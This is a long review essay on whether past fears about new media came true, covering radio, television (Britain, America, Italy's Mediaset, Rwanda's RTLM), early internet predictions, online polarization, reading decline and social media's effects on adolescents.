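Children with television attended Sunday school less regularly in the main survey, but the Norwich check found that future viewers were already attending less before they had a set. The difference therefore could not simply be blamed on the programmes.

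Himmelweit and colleagues found that children who watched television were no more aggressive or maladjusted than those who didn't. A quarter of teachers believed that television made children passive, and half listed tiredness among its main effects, but the comparisons supported neither belief. Viewers read fewer books at first but went back to them after several years. Younger and less able viewers gained as much general knowledge as they would normally pick up in four or five months, while viewers at academically selective grammar schools knew slightly less than the non-viewers they were matched with.

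The study also found that crime plays and horror programmes gave some children nightmares. Teenage girls who watched television were more anxious about growing up and marrying, perhaps because so many of the plays showed unhappy women.

Himmelweit and colleagues defined "addicts" as the 30% of children who watched the most television. These children tended to be insecure and ill at ease with others, as did children without television who went to the cinema very often. The team concluded that insecurity was more likely to cause heavy viewing than to result from it, though they thought heavy viewing could make the insecurity worse. The nervous listeners in Preston's study may have been the same kind of child.

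*Television in the Lives of Our Children* (Schramm, 1961) reported that a separate North American study agreed well with the British one where the two could be compared. An information office funded by American broadcasters found the British results reassuring enough to reprint four chapters for parents. But the main British survey, done in 1955, covered children aged 10 to 14 who could watch only the BBC. The commercial channel ITV, which began later that year, showed far more crime and adventure. When children could get both channels, they watched for about as many hours as before but switched between their favourites. The child audience for information programmes and documentaries fell from 48% to 13%.

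### Orben's cycle

Orben uses the term "technology panic" for a period of intense public worry about one technology, and argues that such panics repeat in four stages. She names the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder up a hill forever.

1. **Panic creation.** A new medium takes up a visible part of children's time, and adults connect it with whatever trend already troubles them, such as delinquency. Many people also assume that technology changes society while society can do little to change technology. Editors, clergy and politicians then describe the medium as a threat to shared values. Evidence rarely calms anyone, because a critic can always reply that the harm will take longer to appear.

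2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain by standing up to an industry on behalf of children, which is easier than dealing with poverty or racial injustice. They leave it to scientists to find an answer, and the scientists receive money and attention for working on the problem.

3. **Reinvention of the wheel.** Researchers have no shared theory that carries over from the last medium, so they start by asking whether the new one harms children in general. Later they find that the effect depends on the child and the programme, and that troubled children may seek the medium out. Then another medium arrives and they go back to the first question. A researcher was already complaining in 1951 that "we seem to go through the same stages".

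4. **No progress and a new panic.** The research is too slow to guide policy. The worry ends when a newer technology attracts it, and people largely forget what the earlier studies found.

This account fits television better than radio or comics. Psychologists showed little interest in radio thrillers, so hardly anyone turned to them for an answer, and Orben acknowledges that scientists played only a small part in the disputes over radio and comics. Her political example is also questionable. She writes that Senator Estes Kefauver made his name by investigating comics and eventually ran for president, but he had already run in 1952, after his televised hearings on organised crime.

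The British television study is a partial exception to the third stage. Himmelweit's team asked from the start which children television affected, through which programmes and in place of what other activities, and they finished in four years. Orben cites their work as good evidence, which she says American officials disregarded when a task force later called television violence "one major contributory factor" in the country's violence. That is a little unfair, since a study of English children watching the BBC could reveal little about American television. Himmelweit's team had also suggested themselves that constantly watching crime series would probably affect some susceptible children.

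The cycle does explain why the worry keeps coming back. The survey-based paper *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* adds that the worry fades because personal experience of a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. They may learn from experience that the danger was imaginary, or they may not notice a loss they grew up with, as may have happened with trained memory after books spread.

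But the cycle doesn't show that the worries were mistaken. Parents would be uneasy about an unfamiliar medium, and senators would hold hearings on it, whether or not it did any harm. The worry about radio thrillers disappeared without anyone refuting it. Orben doesn't claim that the cycle proves such worries wrong, and writes that it is only a matter of time before somebody invents a harmful technology. To find out whether a particular worry was justified, we have to measure the medium's effects.

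### American television and test scores

Gentzkow and Shapiro's study of preschool television, one of the best attempts to measure the medium's effects, found a tiny average gain in later test scores. An earlier version, *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (2006), also explains why previous studies disagreed so much. It compared how much television pupils watched in 1965 with their test scores, adjusting for different sets of other factors. Pupils with better-educated parents tended to watch less and score higher, while pupils whose families owned more household goods tended to watch more and also score higher. Among the same pupils, television therefore seemed to raise scores when the study adjusted for family background but not wealth, and to lower them when it adjusted for wealth but not background.

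They avoided this problem by comparing pupils within the same city. In a city that got television in 1951, the oldest pupils had spent more of their early years without it than the younger ones. If television did harm, the oldest pupils should have scored unusually well compared with the younger ones, but they did not. The estimated gain per preschool year of television was nearly 0.06 standard deviations in reading and about 0.07 in general knowledge, both on the edge of statistical significance. The estimates for mathematics were slightly negative but could easily be due to chance.

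The study could not rule out a small yearly loss, of up to about 0.034 standard deviations. The economists counted five preschool years, from age two to age six, so if each year's effect adds to the last, the total loss could be as much as 0.17 standard deviations, which a school would notice. The best estimate is still a gain of about 0.1 standard deviations over the five years.

Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that some groups of children gained more than others because the effect of television depends on what it replaces. An hour of *Howdy Doody* may teach some words to a child who would otherwise hear few, but a child whose parents would have been reading aloud may learn less by watching it than by listening to them.

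### Berlusconi's channels

A study of commercial television in Italy found a less comforting result. Private broadcasting was illegal there until 1976. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi built up a commercial network, later called Mediaset, that showed soap operas, action series, cartoons and quiz shows, with no news until 1991. The public broadcaster, RAI, concentrated on news, education and political discussion.

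*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) uses data on all 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset was using in 1985, when about half of Italians could get a good picture. It calculates how strong the signal was in each town, and how strong it would have been without mountains in the way. It then compares nearby towns where the terrain happened to help or block reception.

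Towns that received Mediaset's channels early gave Berlusconi's party about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, when he first stood for office, and the difference lasted until 2008. The difference was close to ten points among people who first received the channels before the age of 10 or after 55. By 1990 nearly everyone in Italy could watch Mediaset, so these figures measure only the effect of having it a few years earlier.

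The two age groups seem to have changed for different reasons. Those who had early access as children did worse in literacy and numeracy tests as adults and were less interested in politics. Older viewers became attached to the channels and kept watching when Mediaset introduced news programmes that favoured Berlusconi. His party's advantage disappeared in 2013, but the towns with early access gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, another populist party, led by a former comedian. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019), the published version, reached the same main conclusions.

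Angelucci and De Sio (2023) accept the political difference but dispute the explanation. In *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, they argue that the values the programmes passed on matter more than the programmes' low quality. Which explanation is right affects how we should judge the harm, because almost anyone would count worse reading and arithmetic as a loss, while votes for Berlusconi or a taste for the values in his soap operas are losses only to people who dislike him or those values.

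### Hate radio in Rwanda

The gravest harm in this group involved radio, the oldest of the three media. The station RTLM called for the extermination of Rwanda's Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide, in which militias and civilians killed at least 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi.

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's hills as Durante's team later used Italy's mountains. Hills blocked the station's signal from some villages but not from others nearby. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa, 2009), an early version of the study, measured participation in the violence by the number of people prosecuted for it. *Don't believe in propaganda?* (Blattman, 2010) reported the study's early results, in which full radio coverage raised violence by civilians by 65% and organised violence by 77% compared with no coverage.

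The final version of Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the radio station RTLM. That share is for the whole country, including places that could hardly hear RTLM, so it can be much lower than the effect in a village with full coverage. More of the extra militia violence came from spillovers into neighbouring villages than from places where people could hear the broadcasts.

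In an article for the journal Civil Wars, Gordon Danning disputes the estimate. He summarises the article in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by FIRE, an American group that campaigns for free speech. His main objection is that the study measures where people could receive the station, not whether they listened to it, and that researchers need to know a lot about Rwandans' listening habits before treating the two as the same.

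This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why villages with reception had more prosecutions. If few people listened, either the broadcasts had a very large effect on those who did, or something other than radio caused the difference. For example, hills that block a signal might also slow a militia. So the objection makes the 10% figure less certain, but it doesn't show that the true figure is zero.

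The political scientist Scott Straus argues that radio messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* finds this plausible and notes that an estimate of the station's average effect can't disprove it. In a peaceful country, the same broadcasts might have led only to complaints. Even by Yanagizawa-Drott's figures, about nine-tenths of the violence would have happened without the station.

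### What the station broadcasts, and who owns it

These results do not support a general verdict on radio or television. Television in 1950s America did little or nothing to average test scores, while a few extra years of entertainment channels in Italy seem to have lowered adult skills. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, including in what they measured. The American study compared having television with having none, while the Italian study measured the effect of adding a particular kind of programme where people already had a public broadcaster. In Britain, too, a second channel changed what children watched far more than how long they watched.

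Ownership also mattered. Radio had been in homes elsewhere for seventy years by the time of RTLM, and it became lethal there because extremists ran the station. Critics in the 1930s worried mostly about crime serials, though some feared that radio would create a single mass culture with no dissenting opinions, which was closer to the real danger.

In Italy, the people who worried about ownership identified a real problem early. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1981 against the arrangement that let local stations operate as a national network, and in 1984 prosecutors demanded that the transmitters of Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset be disconnected. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, kept them on the air by decree, and Berlusconi himself became prime minister in 1994.

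A parent or minister who asked only whether radio was dangerous would have missed most of what mattered, but the medium still made some difference. Radio can reach a whole district at once, including people who can't read, and no pamphlet could have done that in Rwanda.

### Waiting for an answer

American children were watching television programmes made for them by 1947, and Gentzkow and Shapiro reported their results almost sixty years later. The Italian results came more than thirty years after Mediaset's expansion, and the first Rwandan estimates came fifteen years after the genocide.

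Only part of this delay was necessary. Nobody could have measured the effect of Mediaset on Berlusconi's vote before he stood for office. But the American pupils sat their tests in 1965, and it was already known when television had reached their cities. For four decades, researchers went on comparing heavy viewers with light ones instead of using this information to measure television's effect.

Himmelweit's team got an answer within four years because the BBC had asked for a study while most homes had no television. American researchers often had to ask families to recall life before they bought a set. Himmelweit and colleagues wrote that if they had waited much longer, they could not have done their study, because they would have run out of children without television.

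## The internet: the predictions of the 1990s and early 2000s

About 14% of American adults used the internet in 1995, and about half did in 2000. The internet spread so quickly that researchers could check many early predictions while the people who made them could still respond.

### Stoll's dismissal and Barlow's declaration

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, published "The Internet? Bah!" in Newsweek's issue of 27 February 1995. The 1995 Blog's *Classic off-target essay appeared 20 years ago* (2015) calls it "breathtakingly off target". Stoll laughed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, but Amazon opened its online bookshop to the public that July. In a passage preserved in an archive of predictions at Elon University, he also wrote that there was no trustworthy way to send money online and that the network had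 no salespeople.

Stoll mostly attacked other people's hopes. Wondermark's *True Stuff* reprints his list of them, which includes telecommuting, virtual communities and more democratic government, and his one-word answer, "Baloney." He was wrong about telecommuting, since Americans now do about a quarter of their paid work at home, but much less clearly wrong about democracy. Another of his complaints still applies. In Gizmodo's *The Internet?*, which quotes the article, he compares the internet to citizens band radio, with its harassment and anonymous threats, and observes that few people listen when nearly everyone shouts. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 41% of American adults said that someone had harassed them online.

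Stoll went wrong partly because the internet he described was about to disappear. *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (WJC, 2018) points out that his 1995 book, *Silicon Snake Oil*, said little about the World Wide Web. In 2010 Stoll cheerfully admitted that his Newsweek article had been badly wrong.

John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, made the opposite mistake. On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that made it a crime to show indecent material to children online. Barlow replied the same day with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). He told the world's governments that they had no right to rule the internet and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He wrote that China, Russia, Singapore and four Western countries were trying to keep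 out the "virus of liberty" by guarding their frontiers, and predicted that this would work only for a short time.

China's government has blocked foreign websites for more than twenty years. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free software for getting around the blocks, and reported in 2019 that nearly half never used it. Hardly any of the others looked at foreign news until the researchers gave them a reason to. Barlow had assumed that people would try to get around such blocks. The Supreme Court struck down the American law in 1997 by applying the Constitution, so Barlow got the result he wanted through one of the governments he had told to leave. He was right that anyone would be able to copy digital work at almost no cost, as record companies soon discovered. *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (Greenberg, 2016) reports that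 he still stood by the declaration two decades later.

### The cyberporn study

The law that angered Barlow was a response to alarm about pornography. In the summer of 1995 the Georgetown Law Journal published a study by Martin Rimm, a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate, and Time made it a cover story titled "Cyberporn". Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that 83.5% of all photographs on the internet were pornographic.

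Rimm's figure described images in certain Usenet newsgroups, which were discussion boards where people went to swap pictures. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University rebutted the study within days. By the study's own figures, pornographic images made up about 3% of Usenet messages, and Usenet carried 11.5% of internet traffic. Multiplying the two puts pornographic images at roughly a third of one per cent of internet traffic. Rimm had also found sexual pictures on only nine of 11,576 websites. Most of the 917,410 files he analysed came from private adult bulletin boards, which were not part of the open internet. Time conceded three weeks later that the study had serious flaws.

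The Senate had voted 84 to 16 for a ban on indecency before Time's story appeared, so the study did not create the law. The study's failure also does not show that parents' worries were baseless. Grassley was badly wrong about 1995, but children's exposure to online pornography became common within about a decade. In a national survey that University of New Hampshire researchers published in 2007, 42% of internet users aged 10 to 17 had seen it in the past year, two-thirds of them only by accident.

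It is harder to say how much harm this did. Nobody can ethically assign children to see pornography, and those who seek it out may already differ from those who don't, just as heavy radio listeners may differ from light ones. Confirmed cases of child sexual abuse in the United States fell by about 60% between 1992 and 2010. That is evidence against an increase in sexual crime large enough to outweigh all other influences, but it doesn't rule out smaller harms. The legal argument has since moved back in the worried parents' favour, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages.

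### The lonely families of Pittsburgh

The fear that the internet would make people lonely was tested much better. A team led by Robert Kraut, also at Carnegie Mellon, measured how lonely people were before they went online, then measured the same people again after the internet had changed.

In 1995 and 1996 the team gave computers and internet connections to families in Pittsburgh, recruited through school journalism programmes and community organisations. Software recorded how long each person spent online and how much email they sent. *Internet paradox* (1998) followed 169 people in 73 households through their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, have fewer friends and acquaintances, and feel slightly lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people used the internet mainly to communicate,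 which normally does them good.

The effects were small. HealthyPlace reports that depression rose by 0.03 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, for each hour spent online per week. Newspaper coverage was less restrained. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, a later review by the same laboratory, quotes the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace".

The study's design was much stronger than that of Mary Preston's comparison of radio listeners. The team allowed for how depressed people had been at the start, and *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being* reports no sign that lonely or depressed people went on to use the internet more. But the study had no control group, and a family quarrel or a lost job could have made someone both unhappier and more eager to be online.

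*Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2001; published in a journal in 2002) reported on a further survey of 208 of the participants in February 1998, by which time most of the bad effects had gone. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) compared the two periods. In the first 12 to 18 months, greater internet use went with increases in depressive symptoms and loneliness. Afterwards, greater use went with decreases in depressive symptoms and had no connection with loneliness. The losses in family conversation and social circles had also disappeared, and only stress still rose with use.

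Several things might explain this. The families may have got over the novelty and gone back to their friends. They had also been unusually sociable at the start, so they had more social contact to lose than most people. In 1995 few of their friends and relatives were online, so using the computer took time away from nearly everyone they knew, but over the next three years the number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled. Online services also improved, adding instant messaging, more news and shopping. Kraut favoured this last kind of explanation, telling Carnegie Mellon News (*New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful*, 2001) that the internet had become "a better place to be and live".

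The team could not separate these explanations by studying the original families, who gained experience in the same years that their friends came online. So it also followed 446 people around Pittsburgh who had recently bought a computer or a television, from early 1998 to early 1999. In this group, people who used the internet more saw more of their friends and family in person, gained friends and were in better spirits. They also felt slightly more stress, knew a little less about Pittsburgh and were less inclined to stay there. If inexperience had caused the early harm, people getting online in 1998 should have suffered it too. This suggests that inexperience is a less likely explanation than changes in the internet or the arrival of people's friends on it. The inference is not certain, because the second group included fewer computer novices and the team relied on people's own reports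 of how much they went online.

Kraut's team had hoped to run a randomized comparison. It offered free internet service to a random half of the households that had bought computers, and gave the other half $225. After six months 94% of the first group were online, but so were 84% of the second. With a gap of only ten percentage points, the comparison would show any effect of internet access at a tenth of its real size, which would be too small to detect in a few hundred people. Himmelweit and colleagues had worried about the same problem with television, that they would run out of children without it.

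Although the average result was good, introverts who used the internet more became lonelier, while extraverts who did so became less lonely. A national survey of 922 people, which began in late 2000 when far more of their friends were online, also found harm again. Over a year, people who used the internet more became more depressed. Talking with friends and family online was associated with less depression, and meeting strangers with more. This makes the absence of friends the most convincing explanation of the original result, though people who are becoming depressed might also look for strangers to talk to.

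Later research on adults is mostly reassuring about loneliness, but less so about civic life. Cotten (2014) followed 3,075 retired Americans from 2002 to 2008 and found that internet use made depression less likely. Two natural experiments looked at social life more broadly. In parts of East Germany, the German telephone company had laid a type of fibre in the 1990s that turned out to be unable to carry broadband. Stefan Bauernschuster and two colleagues used this mistake to compare households, and found no sign that broadband reduced social activities. But in Britain, where connections are slower the further a home is from the telephone exchange, Andrea Geraci and colleagues found that fast internet reduced civic and political activity, such as volunteering and involvement in parties. They found no significant effect on contact with family and friends.

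### Sunstein and the Daily Me

Sceptics of the internet also feared for democracy. In *Electronic Communities* (1996), Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson modelled how better search and screening tools could either bring people together or split them into narrow groups, and called the split "cyberbalkanization". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous in *Republic.com* (2001).

Sunstein (2001), in *Democracy and the Internet*, listed services that let people choose their own news, music and television, and asked what would happen if everybody read only a "Daily Me", a phrase he took from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT. Such a reader would miss the stories that people come across in an ordinary newspaper but would never have picked, and she would share fewer experiences with her fellow citizens.

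He also expected like-minded groups to become more extreme. If people who think taxes are rather high discuss them together, most of the arguments they hear will be for lower taxes, and members who want the others' approval will lean the same way. The group will end up wanting large, immediate cuts. Experiments in more than a dozen countries had found this pattern, which psychologists call group polarization. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* gives an example from American courts. The gap between the votes of judges appointed by Republicans and by Democrats was 10% on mixed panels and 30% when they sat only with judges from their own side.

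In a letter printed with a reply as Sunstein and Fallows (2002), Sunstein wrote that many people were using the internet to narrow their horizons, but that he had never suggested most were. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied that he was relieved to hear the problem might not be so serious. In an earlier Boston Review forum, Schudson had objected that the concern was exaggerated because people share experiences in everyday life as well as through the media, and Garfinkel had argued that audiences had been splitting up for reasons unrelated to the internet.

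Early evidence gave little support to Sunstein's prediction about sorting. In 2011 the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how far American conservatives and liberals visited different news sites. The average conservative's sites had an audience that was about 61% conservative, and the average liberal's sites had one that was about 53% conservative. This gap of 7.5 percentage points was smaller than the gap for national newspapers and a quarter of the gap for circles of trusted friends. Sunstein's prediction looks closer to right for social media. During the 2020 election, half of what the typical American Facebook user saw came from people and pages that shared the user's politics.

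This did not necessarily make Americans more hostile to each other. Hostility between the parties' supporters has certainly grown. But Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, combined eight measures of polarization and found that between 1996 and 2016 it grew more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who used the internet far more. A companion paper, *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, reports that Donald Trump, if anything, did better than earlier Republican candidates among the people least active online.

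This is strong evidence against the internet as the main cause, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. Gentzkow points out that polarized young people could influence their grandparents, or that social media could change what older people see on television. In a brief for the Cato Institute, he and his co-authors argued that such spillovers would have to be very large to make the internet the main driver. They later compared twelve rich democracies over four decades. The internet had spread in all twelve, but hostility between parties had grown in six, fastest in the United States, and fallen in the other six.

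Studies of where and when fast connections arrived do find an effect on polarization. American states have different rules about laying cables along public roads, which makes broadband easier to get in some states than in others. Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar used these differences and found that broadband increased hostility between partisans in both 2004 and 2008, and that people who had it read more partisan media. Their finding assumes that states with easier rules had not become more partisan for some other reason. The economist Nikita Melnikov used a similar approach, combining data on the spread of 3G mobile internet with more than 1.7 million survey responses. After 3G arrived, Democrats moved left and Republicans moved right, but mostly among people who did not use social media. Boxell and colleagues had found a similar pattern by age.

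*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* concludes that internet use increased polarization in established democracies. Schüller found that broadband raised turnout in national elections, but the shifts it caused between parties were probably temporary.

In 2020 academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments yet on whether social media polarizes people. In a study of 23,377 Facebook users, they cut the share of like-minded content in some users' feeds by about a third for three months. This had no measurable effect on how extreme those users' views were or how much they disliked the other party. Showing posts in chronological order instead of letting the algorithm choose them didn't reduce polarization either. In a separate experiment with about 35,000 people, the researchers paid some of them to leave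 Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the US presidential election, and leaving had little or no effect on polarization.

These results give little reason to expect a quick fix, but they do not show that the platforms are harmless. Facebook could still influence each participant's friends, newspapers and politicians, so the experiments could not detect an effect on the country as a whole. Critics also noted that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the time of the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison contained less of it than usual.

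More recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, suggest that the order of posts in a feed affects its users. In a study that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in Science in 2025, software reordered the feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer posts attacking the other party felt about two degrees warmer towards it, on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about two degrees colder. The team compared the size of these changes to three years of the national trend in feelings towards the other party.

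Germain Gauthier and colleagues, writing in Nature in 2026, randomly gave nearly 5,000 American users of X either the algorithm's feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on several political issues to the right, but switching it off did not move them back, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists it had led them to follow. Neither change affected hostility between parties. The asymmetry in political views means that an experiment that takes something away from long-standing users, as the Facebook ones did, may miss the effect it had when they first got it.

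Sunstein was right about the direction of change for some people and some websites, but the effect he warned about probably explains only a modest part of why Americans came to dislike each other so much.

### Has the internet damaged reading?

In *The Gutenberg Elegies* (1994) the critic Sven Birkerts warned that electronic media would destroy the habit of slow, absorbed reading. In 2008 Nicholas Carr complained that this was happening to his own mind. In 2025 the British columnist James Marriott went further and announced "the dawn of the post-literate society". Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble* objects that Marriott's argument is close to circular, because anyone who treats literacy as the cornerstone of civilisation will see any drop in reading as a decline in civilisation.

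People read less for pleasure than they used to. In 2025 Jessica Bone and colleagues analysed twenty years of the American Time Use Survey, in which more than 236,000 people described what they had done the day before. The share who had read for pleasure fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, even though the researchers counted magazines, e-books and audiobooks. In Britain the National Literacy Trust found in 2025 that a third of children aged 8 to 18 enjoyed reading in their free time, the lowest share in the twenty years it has asked.

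Adults in many countries also read less well than they used to. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests how well adults understand written texts. Average literacy was significantly higher in 2023 than in the first round of tests, about a decade earlier, in only two countries, Finland and Denmark. In the United States, the share of adults in the lowest bands rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

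These findings don't show that the internet caused the declines. Everyone got it at about the same time, so the surveys have no comparison group without it. Literary reading in America was already falling between 1982 and 1992, before homes had the internet. The recent drop in American literacy came when most adults had been online for well over a decade, which fits smartphones or the pandemic better than the internet in general. Ageing and immigration also change who takes the tests. The time diaries may count an hour spent reading a long article on a phone as computer use. Weaker reading skills could also be a cause of the decline in reading for fun rather than a result of it, since people who find reading difficult have less reason to do it for fun.

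Better comparisons exist for narrower questions. In England, neighbouring houses on different telephone exchanges can have very different broadband speeds. Benjamin Faber and two colleagues compared such houses and found that faster connections had no effect on pupils' exam results between 2002 and 2008. By contrast, Pablo Delgado and colleagues pooled 54 studies in 2018 and found that people understand a text slightly less well on a screen than on paper, particularly when they are short of time. Neither study tested whether someone who grew up online can still finish a long novel such as *Middlemarch*. Spending several hours a day on a phone probably reduces the time people spend reading books, but nobody has measured by how much. Even if people read less, they may not have lost the ability that algon33 thinks the internet destroyed.

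### The four questions

| Warning | Did the change happen? | Did the internet cause it? | How large was it? | Whose loss was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children will see pornography | Yes | Almost certainly | Exposure is common; the harm is uncertain | Children, and parents who object |
| Users will become lonely | For some, especially early on | Probably, in part | Small on average | Introverts, and people who talk mainly to strangers |
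| Citizens will split into hostile camps | Yes in the United States, but not everywhere | In part | Probably modest | Anyone who needs opponents to cooperate |
| People will stop reading at length | Reading for pleasure fell | Plausible but unproven | The internet's share is unknown | People who value books for more than information |

Values matter most in the third row. Sunstein thought a democracy needs shared experiences and unwelcome encounters. But a gay teenager in a small town in 1999 already had many unwelcome encounters, and a like-minded group online might have helped him a great deal.

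### Harms that few people noticed coming

Some of the internet's most serious harms played little part in these public arguments. Specialists had described several of them in print.

Advertisers follow people around the web mainly with cookies, small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. An advertising company whose ads appear on thousands of sites can use its own cookie to recognise the same browser on all of them. Engineers foresaw this, and their technical standard for cookies, published in February 1997, required browsers to refuse cookies from sites other than the one being visited unless the user chose otherwise. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the main browsers, ignored the warning and accepted these cookies by default. The warning was correct, at least if the tracking counts as a harm, and many people seem to think it does. In 2021, when Apple began requiring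 iPhone apps to ask users for permission to track them, most users refused.

Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is older than the web. In 1989 an American biologist, Joseph Popp, posted about 20,000 infected floppy disks to people interested in AIDS research, with a demand for $189 payable to a box in Panama. His encryption was easy to break. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung warned of a stronger version, explaining how an attacker could use encryption that only the attacker could undo and demand payment in electronic money. Most of the public heard nothing about ransomware in the 1990s. By 2013 criminals were using this method on a large scale, with payment in bitcoin. The economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay estimate that attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public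 insurance for older people, from 2016 to 2021.

Stoll reassured readers that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. He was thinking about the news, but American papers depended on advertising, and classified advertisements for jobs, flats and used cars were among their most profitable pages. Marshall McLuhan had written in 1964 that the press would fold if people found another easy source for such notices. In 1992 Robert Kaiser, the managing editor of the Washington Post, returned from a conference in Japan and urged his colleagues to start designing electronic classifieds before somebody else did. American newspapers' advertising income peaked at about $49 billion in 2005 and had fallen below $10 billion by 2022.

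The effects of this on politics were harder to foresee. Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, opened in different American cities in different years, and some newspapers depended on classifieds much more than others. Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin used these differences to measure its effects between 1995 and 2009. Newspapers that relied heavily on classifieds cut their staff after Craigslist arrived, and cut political editors especially hard. They covered politics less and lost readers, who did not make up for the loss with other news. More people then voted a straight party line, and more extreme candidates ran for Congress and won.

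Much of that loss was an externality, because it fell on voters whether or not they had ever sold anything online. McLuhan and Kaiser had foreseen the threat to the newspaper business but not this harm to voters. Sunstein did worry about what would happen to democracy without general newspapers, but he expected readers to abandon them for the Daily Me, when in fact advertisers left first.

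## Social media and adolescents: a warning still being judged

Historians can compare warnings about printing or radio with what happened afterwards, but the warning that social media damages adolescents' mental health is too recent for that, because the children concerned are still growing up. Researchers still disagree about it, and some governments have acted before the question is settled.

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, separate the question of whether the platforms are safe for a teenager who uses them in the usual way today from the question of whether their spread in the early 2010s caused much of the rise in depression and anxiety that followed. The answers could differ, since a product can hurt many of its users and still account for little of a national trend.

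### The case against the platforms

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, noticed that American teenagers' survey results worsened sharply around 2012, when about half of Americans had a smartphone. She blamed phones and social media in her 2017 book *iGen*, and Jonathan Haidt of New York University took the argument to a much larger audience in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). In one federal survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2011 to 29% in 2021. Suicides and hospital visits for self-harm rose too, so a greater willingness to talk about feelings can't explain the whole trend.

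The decline also occurred outside the United States. Haidt and Rausch cite PISA, an international school test that also asks pupils about their lives. Between 2015 and 2018, the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 between 2012 and 2018.

Critics of the platforms suggest several ways social media could harm teenagers. Twenge emphasises lost sleep. She told WNYC's *The truth about teens, social media and the mental health crisis* that 22% of American girls aged about 15 or 16 spend seven or more hours a day on social media, and that the share of older pupils who sleep seven hours or less rose from a third in 2010 to nearly half in 2021. Teenagers may also compare themselves with their classmates' best photographs, or see their friends less in person. Haidt thinks the damage is worst around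 puberty, and cites a study that found the closest link between heavy use and poor mental health at ages 11 to 13 for girls, and at 14 and 15 for boys.

Some harms of social media don't depend on whether it causes depression. In a survey that Arturo Béjar led inside Instagram, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance on the platform in the past week. Haidt and Rausch say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents experience such harms every year.

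Wertham thought comics harmed the children who read them, but Haidt makes the broader claim that social media also harms teenagers who have never opened an account. In his newsletter, After Babel, he calls this a cohort effect. When a girl's friends move their social life online, she can follow them or be left out. She may be worse off if she quits alone, even though they would all gain by quitting together. The experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues on the price of leaving TikTok supports the idea that users can be trapped this way, though it measured what students would pay and not their mental health.

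### The case for doubt

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, published an analysis of three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Those who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Eating potatoes regularly had nearly as strong a link with low well-being. In *Improving Transparency*, the version of the analysis in her thesis, Orben judges that the association is probably too small to justify a policy change.

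Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that the link may run the other way, because young people who are already struggling use the platforms more, or use them differently. Himmelweit's team had reached a similar view of insecure children and television. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils for three school years from the age of 11. In 2025 they reported no evidence that heavier use of social media led to more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later.

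International trends are also less uniform than the PISA figures suggest. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) write in the *Executive summary* of that year's World Happiness Report that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than 15 years ago. Elsewhere, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common. The sharpest drops are in English-speaking countries, according to SDSN's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026). In the PISA data, life satisfaction rose significantly only in South Korea, one of the most connected countries in the world.

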